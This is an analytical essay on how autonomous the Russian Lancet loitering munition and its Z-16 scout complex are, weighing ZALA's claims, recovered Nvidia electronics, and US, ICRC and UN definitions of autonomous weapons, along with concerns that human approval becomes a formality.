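In June 2026 the defence ministry's channel Звезда announced that a Lancet had destroyed an armoured vehicle "with the help of AI". According to Звезда, an operator on a "free hunt", a search with no target assigned in advance, found and followed the vehicle before the AI system locked on. The vehicle was supposedly moving at more than 130 km/h, faster than the listed cruising speed of either the Z-16 or the Lancet-3, so the operator may have followed it only with the camera, or the ministry may have exaggerated its speed.

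### Choosing what to attack

Shevchuk also made the strongest recent claim that software can choose targets. After describing how the aircraft classifies a target, Shevchuk said that it could strike autonomously "if there is such a task from the operator".

The remark's meaning depends on the task. If the operator tells the munition to attack the howitzer now on the screen, a person has chosen the target and the software carries out the attack. If the operator tells it to attack any armoured vehicle it finds along a road, the person has chosen a category and the software picks the vehicle. Shevchuk did not explain which kind of task the remark referred to. Shevchuk made it during a tour of ZALA's products at a military exercise, and Biryukov's article does not link it specifically to the Lancet.

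ZALA's phrase "priority targets" raises a similar problem, because somebody has to decide beforehand that, say, a rocket launcher matters more than a truck. If software applies that ranking and shows the operator only two of ten vehicles, the operator still makes the final choice, but only from those two.

In other descriptions, a person makes the decision to attack. The defence ministry text on ZALA's Telegram channel describes the Lancet staying over the battlefield "awaiting a command". Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention, NACP (2024), wrote that the Lancet attacks after a command from its operator. Agreement between the two sides in the war makes this more credible, though the Ukrainian agency was mainly documenting foreign parts and may have taken its description from Russian publicity. ZALA's account of IRRA, in which the operator gives confirmation before the lock, is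 more specific than Shevchuk's remark. ZALA benefits from making its weapon sound independent, so it had little commercial reason to invent the operator's part, although it may want to reassure buyers who worry about losing control.

### What the electronics can prove

Recovered Lancets provide physical evidence that ZALA did not choose to release. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, identified numerous Western components in downed Lancet-3s. The part most relevant to the software is the Jetson TX2, a small Nvidia computer made to run AI on machines such as drones. According to Best of AI's summary of Hambling, Russia still seemed able to get it through the Chinese marketplace Alibaba despite sanctions.

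A TX2 can process camera images on board, so its presence makes ZALA's claims about tracking and recognition technically plausible. Its presence does not show what program was running or what the crew allowed that program to do. The same computer could draw a box around a possible target for an operator to approve, or start an attack without an operator's approval.

Nvidia Jetson computers appear both in Russian drones that Ukrainians describe as choosing their own targets and in the Lancet, which they describe as dependent on its operator. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, described a new drone with a Jetson module that could identify targets autonomously, and contrasted it with the Lancet, which "relies heavily on operator input". In 2026 Mathrubhumi summarised a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian officials and specialists said that Russian drones were selecting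 targets without a person controlling the final decision. Investigators had found a newer Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, in at least one of them, but the summary does not identify that drone as a Lancet.

Video has a different weakness. Freedberg noted in Breaking Defense that a box that follows a target requires some form of object-recognition algorithm, but that footage alone cannot show whether the box only highlights the target for a person. A vehicle's name on the screen is evidence that the software classified it, but an operator may still have pressed a button before the clip began.

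Soldiers can describe that step, as Arbalet did, but an operator sees only what the display shows and may not know how the software reached its result. The best evidence would be a recording of the whole mission, including the operator's commands, and the software version used. Neither ZALA nor the Russian military appears to have released such a recording.

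## How autonomous is the Lancet once the whole complex is counted?

Under most official definitions, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who chooses the target. A munition can search, recognise vehicles and steer itself without counting as autonomous, provided a person decides what it attacks. With the Lancet, that person could be a member of the Z-16's crew, an officer at the command post or the Lancet's own operator.

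### What counts as autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, does not bind Russia, but it is useful here because it spells out what software may do. It counts a weapon as autonomous if the weapon, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can stop but that don't need the operator's approval to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find possible targets, show them to the operator and home in on the chosen one.

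This wording may already be out of date. According to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the White House ordered the Pentagon in a memorandum on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether a new version has come out. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that an update would be enough.

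The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats this definition and the American one as variations of the same view, that an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human input at the time. According to a 2020 study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, quoted by Bode and Watts, the weapon applies force when its sensor data match a "target profile", a stored description of the kind of object it should hit.

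The United Nations talks have not produced an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Working drafts from 2024 and 2025 described such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can select and engage a target without human intervention. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the Guardian's reporting, attributes the failure to objections from Russia, which makes the Lancet. More than 100 states had wanted a new law. The conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument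 that may carry no legal obligations.

### Three strikes

The table applies the American and Red Cross definitions to three situations. Its classifications are interpretations, since neither body has ruled on the Lancet. The UN drafts would probably lead to the same classifications as the American directive.

| Situation | What the software does | US directive | Red Cross approach |
|---|---|---|---|
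| A Z-16 crew finds a howitzer, an operator confirms it, the link drops and the Lancet finishes the dive | Keeps the munition on the chosen object | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| A crew sends a Lancet to an area, where it picks an object itself | Searches, recognises, chooses and homes in | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Software on a Z-16 proposes targets and a person approves each one in seconds | Searches, recognises and perhaps ranks | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, but human control is in doubt |

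The confirmed howitzer is the easiest case to classify, because the directive explicitly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to home in on a selected target, and losing the link does not change who selected it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, written before the 2023 revision, likewise excludes loitering munitions that wait and then engage a target a person has already designated. If the Lancet had no target lock and crews always steered it by hand, as Ketl's crew did, the directive wouldn't cover it at all, because manually guided munitions are excluded.

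Under the directive, a Lancet that chooses its own target is autonomous even if the operator has specified a type of target or a model of tank. It is semi-autonomous if the operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Shevchuk said ZALA's aircraft could strike autonomously if the operator set such a task, but the directive's classification would depend on what the task was. A Lancet told to attack any armoured vehicle along a road would be autonomous, but one told to attack a particular column would be semi-autonomous, even if its software chose which vehicle in the column to hit.

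Some strikes would be harder to classify. Suppose a Z-16 crew reports a howitzer, and the Lancet loses its link on the way, before its operator has confirmed anything on the camera. The munition flies to the reported position, finds a howitzer and attacks. ZALA does not describe the Lancet working this way, but under the directive a similar weapon, a homing munition that locks on after launch, can be semi-autonomous if its users' procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in view when its seeker switches on. A minute-old report of a lone howitzer in a field might meet that standard, but a 25-minute-old report probably would not, because the gun may have driven off and been replaced by another vehicle.

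The same munition with the same software could therefore fall into either category, depending on how recently the Z-16's crew had seen the target. Under the Red Cross approach, both strikes might count as autonomous, because a match between the camera image and a stored profile would trigger the attack in both cases.

The directive's definitions set no minimum time for an approval, which may take only seconds. Software may find potential targets and show them to operators as long as the operators keep control of the decision. A separate part of the directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a British parliamentary committee, Watts calls this standard ambiguous and "possibly elastic".

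The Lancet itself is much harder to classify than any of these strikes. The American definition covers what a weapon can do as well as what crews do with it. If a weapon has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, the Pentagon generally requires senior officials to approve it before development and again before use. Purely semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Under that rule, a setting that let the Lancet choose its own target would make it an autonomous weapon, even if no crew had ever used the setting. According to Bode and Watts, the loitering munitions in their catalogue, including the Lancet-3, appear to have such a latent capability. Watts also warns that open sources generally cannot show whether a system is an autonomous weapon, because outsiders cannot verify the operator's role in a strike.

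### What the scout adds to human control

Much of the worry about loitering munitions is that crews can launch them before anyone has found a target. Bode and Watts argue that this makes it hard to predict when and where force will be used. They quote the campaign group Article 36, which holds that human control shrinks as a weapon operates independently over a larger area and for longer.

The Z-16 reduces both. A Lancet-3 that has flown 40 km to search on its own has 10 to 18 minutes of flight left, enough to cover 13 to 33 km at its listed speeds. If it chose its own target, it could attack anywhere along that path. In the strikes that the Russian defence ministry describes, people find and confirm a specific target before the Lancet crew gets the task.

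The complex also gives people more chances to stop a mistake. According to Bode and Watts, the operator of the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition with a camera, chooses the area, can redirect the munition in flight, inspects the target before authorising the attack and can call the attack off. A Lancet operator with a working link may have similar options, although Russian accounts do not confirm all of them. The Z-16's crew and the command post add two checks before launch, and the relay makes it more likely that the operator can still intervene near the end of the flight.

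On this evidence, the Lancet is less autonomous in ordinary use than the weapon Kalashnikov advertised in 2019, which supposedly found and hit targets by itself. But this conclusion depends on people searching for targets and checking them, and ZALA is advertising software that would take over the search.

### When approval becomes a formality

Critics reply that a person can approve every target and still have little control. Bode and Watts warn that human control over particular targeting decisions may become "more nominal than meaningful". They explain in a 2023 post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog that people under stress may trust a system's output uncritically (automation bias) and may not know enough about the situation to doubt the target it suggests.

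SIPRI researchers Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun examined the same problem in June 2025. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026), summarises their argument. AI systems that support military decisions select potential targets but leave the final decision to an operator. As they speed up the work, the operator receives more recommendations and has less time to check each one. In the extreme case, the operator presses a button without any independent assessment, and the system works much like an autonomous weapon even though a person formally makes the final decision.

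Suppose software on a Z-16 marks five military and 25 civilian vehicles on a busy road in five minutes, which gives an officer ten seconds to check each one. An officer who approves all the military vehicles and rejects 20 of the civilian ones would still approve five attacks on civilian vehicles, as many as on military ones. These numbers are invented, but they show that a person can catch most of the software's mistakes and still approve too many attacks on civilian vehicles.

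Molfar also cites work by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, on what makes human control effective. Besides an abort button, it depends on the quality of the display, the operator's training, the difficulty of the task and the time available. Outsiders know little about these other factors for the Lancet. Arbalet's account of pressing "the combat mode" after the AI captures the target shows that the crew has a command to give, but not how carefully they look first.

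Approval may be more than a formality in many Lancet strikes. A howitzer among trees is easier to judge than 30 vehicles on a road, and a Z-16 crew can keep watching the howitzer. Watts's evidence that operators lose track of how targeting decisions are made comes from air defence systems, which have to react very quickly. A Lancet takes 22 to 30 minutes to fly 40 km, so an officer who approved a target hastily could look again during the flight. The flight would be shorter near the front, and a unit handling many targets might not use the time.

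The final confirmation may be more hurried, because IRRA marks an object when the Lancet is already in the air with limited time left. The crew may lose an expensive munition if it rejects every mark, so it has a reason to accept a doubtful one.

Neither ZALA nor the defence ministry appears to have released figures on how many proposed targets Russian officers reject. A rejection rate near zero would suggest either that the software is very good or that the officers check very little, and reviewing a sample of the approved targets could show which.

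Better terminology might help regulators. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published during the Geneva conference, urges states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that "meaningful" is too vague and proposes "mindful" control, based on deliberate and conscious judgment. A person who approves 30 targets in five minutes would have trouble meeting that standard, but a regulator would still need to find out how the person worked.

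### What the operator's confirmation covers

Even a careful confirmation covers only what the operator saw at the time. Bode and Watts note that commanders must make "context-dependent and time-bound" judgments about whether an attack is necessary, proportionate and aimed at a lawful target. A howitzer is still a military target after the link breaks, but the judgment that an attack would not cause excessive harm to civilians can quickly become wrong.

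How quickly depends partly on the Lancet's distance from the target. If an operator could confirm a target from 3 km away and the link then failed, a Lancet flying at 110 km/h would take more than a minute and a half to arrive. In that time, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 1.4 km. The Z-16's crew might see the car approaching on their own video but have no way to call off the attack.

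It is a more basic failure when the lock moves to another object, because then nobody has chosen what the Lancet hits. One lock reportedly jumped from a vehicle to debris. The American directive would still call the weapon semi-autonomous, since that category depends on what the weapon "is intended" to engage. If the lock moved to a civilian car and the Lancet hit it, the directive would class the strike as an "unintended engagement". This definition makes sense for deciding which weapons need a special review, but a buyer could easily take "semi-autonomous" to mean that the Lancet will hit only what its operator chose.

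The directive's rules on design and testing cover this risk. A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more operator input before continuing. A Lancet without a link cannot get more input, so it would have to detect that its lock had gone wrong and break off. ZALA advertises the ability to finish an attack after losing contact, and its published descriptions of IRRA do not include the conditions, if any, under which the munition would abandon one. A Lancet could therefore fit the semi-autonomous definition and still fail to meet the American rules for such weapons.

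### The munition or the complex?

Assessing the munition alone leaves out much of what determines who chose the target. If software on the Z-16 picks out a vehicle and an officer approves it without checking properly, the Lancet appears to be an ordinary guided weapon following human orders. The American directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so the Z-16 by itself could fall outside the rules even though its software had the most influence on the choice. Assessing only the munition can also overstate autonomy, because a Lancet flying its last kilometre without a link looks autonomous to anyone who does not know that a person had confirmed the target.

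In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue that officials still apply the American test mainly to the drone or munition that delivers the force, while software elsewhere increasingly assigns the targets. They would count as an autonomous weapon system any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or runs as software that commands one. The test would then apply to targeting software on a Z-16 or at a command post as well as to the Lancet.

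The definition CSIS published would not cover every case that worries the critics. It still exempts systems that need a person's approval, so software would fall outside it even if an officer were approving targets every few seconds. CSIS published the proposal as part of an argument that the United States should adopt autonomous warfare faster, not mainly to decide how much attention an approval requires.

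If the whole complex is treated as the weapon, an assessment of its autonomy would include the Z-16's software and both crews. The phrase "integrated combination" in the UN drafts could be read that way. But almost every complex includes a person somewhere, so an inspector who asks only whether people are involved could miss a mode in which one Lancet chooses its own target. Dividing the work can also hide a lack of checking. The Z-16's crew may report a vehicle because the software marked it, the command post may approve it because the crew reported it, and the Lancet's operator may confirm it because the command post approved it. Three people would then have agreed to the attack without any of them independently checking the target.

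To understand a particular strike, it is better to follow it through the complex, from first sighting to impact, and ask at each step what the software did and what a person could see, reject or stop. A record of one strike won't show any mode the crew didn't use, so a government deciding whether to buy or ban the Lancet would also have to inspect the munition and its software.

### How far away is full autonomy?

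In November 2026 Molfar, a Ukrainian institute, argued that making a system fully autonomous needs no new technology if it already attacks targets approved by an operator. Computers such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin can already detect and classify possible targets, so the developer would only have to let the weapon attack without waiting for approval. Molfar was writing about Russian drones and cruise missiles in general, and it has an interest in drawing attention to the threat. Its argument still applies to the Lancet if ZALA's descriptions of IRRA are accurate, since a system that marks targets, waits for confirmation and then locks on already has most of the necessary parts.

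Wahid Nawabi, the head of the American company AeroVironment, has made a similar claim about its Switchblade munition. According to Bode and Watts, he said the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". AeroVironment gains from making its products sound advanced, but its interests differ from those of a Ukrainian institute.

Bondar and Mande seem to disagree, writing that no one has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", although they think Russia's V2U drone comes closest. They are describing a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellites, identifies a target and decides how to strike it. Directive 3000.09 requires much less for a weapon to count as autonomous. A Lancet that flew to a map square and attacked the first thing its software labelled a tank would qualify, even if the label was often wrong. Molfar is probably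 right that ZALA could build that weapon with existing technology, but building one that reliably picks lawful targets is much harder.

Molfar thinks poor reliability may not hold Russia back, arguing that even a 25% error rate would not matter if the weapons were cheap and numerous enough. This argument fits the cheapest drones better than the Lancet. At the 2023 price of about $35,000 each, five wasted Lancets out of 20 would cost about $175,000, and the calculation leaves out harm to people near the wrong targets.

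Communications may matter more than price. According to Molfar, Russia is interested in full autonomy because long-range weapons cannot hunt moving targets under human control without satellite links or a network of relays. The Z-16 serves as a relay for the Lancet, so within the complex's range crews can usually attack moving targets while keeping a person involved in the decision. Ukrainian jamming already gave Russia a reason to automate the last part of the flight. If the link often failed before the operator could confirm a target, Russia would have a similar reason to stop requiring confirmation.
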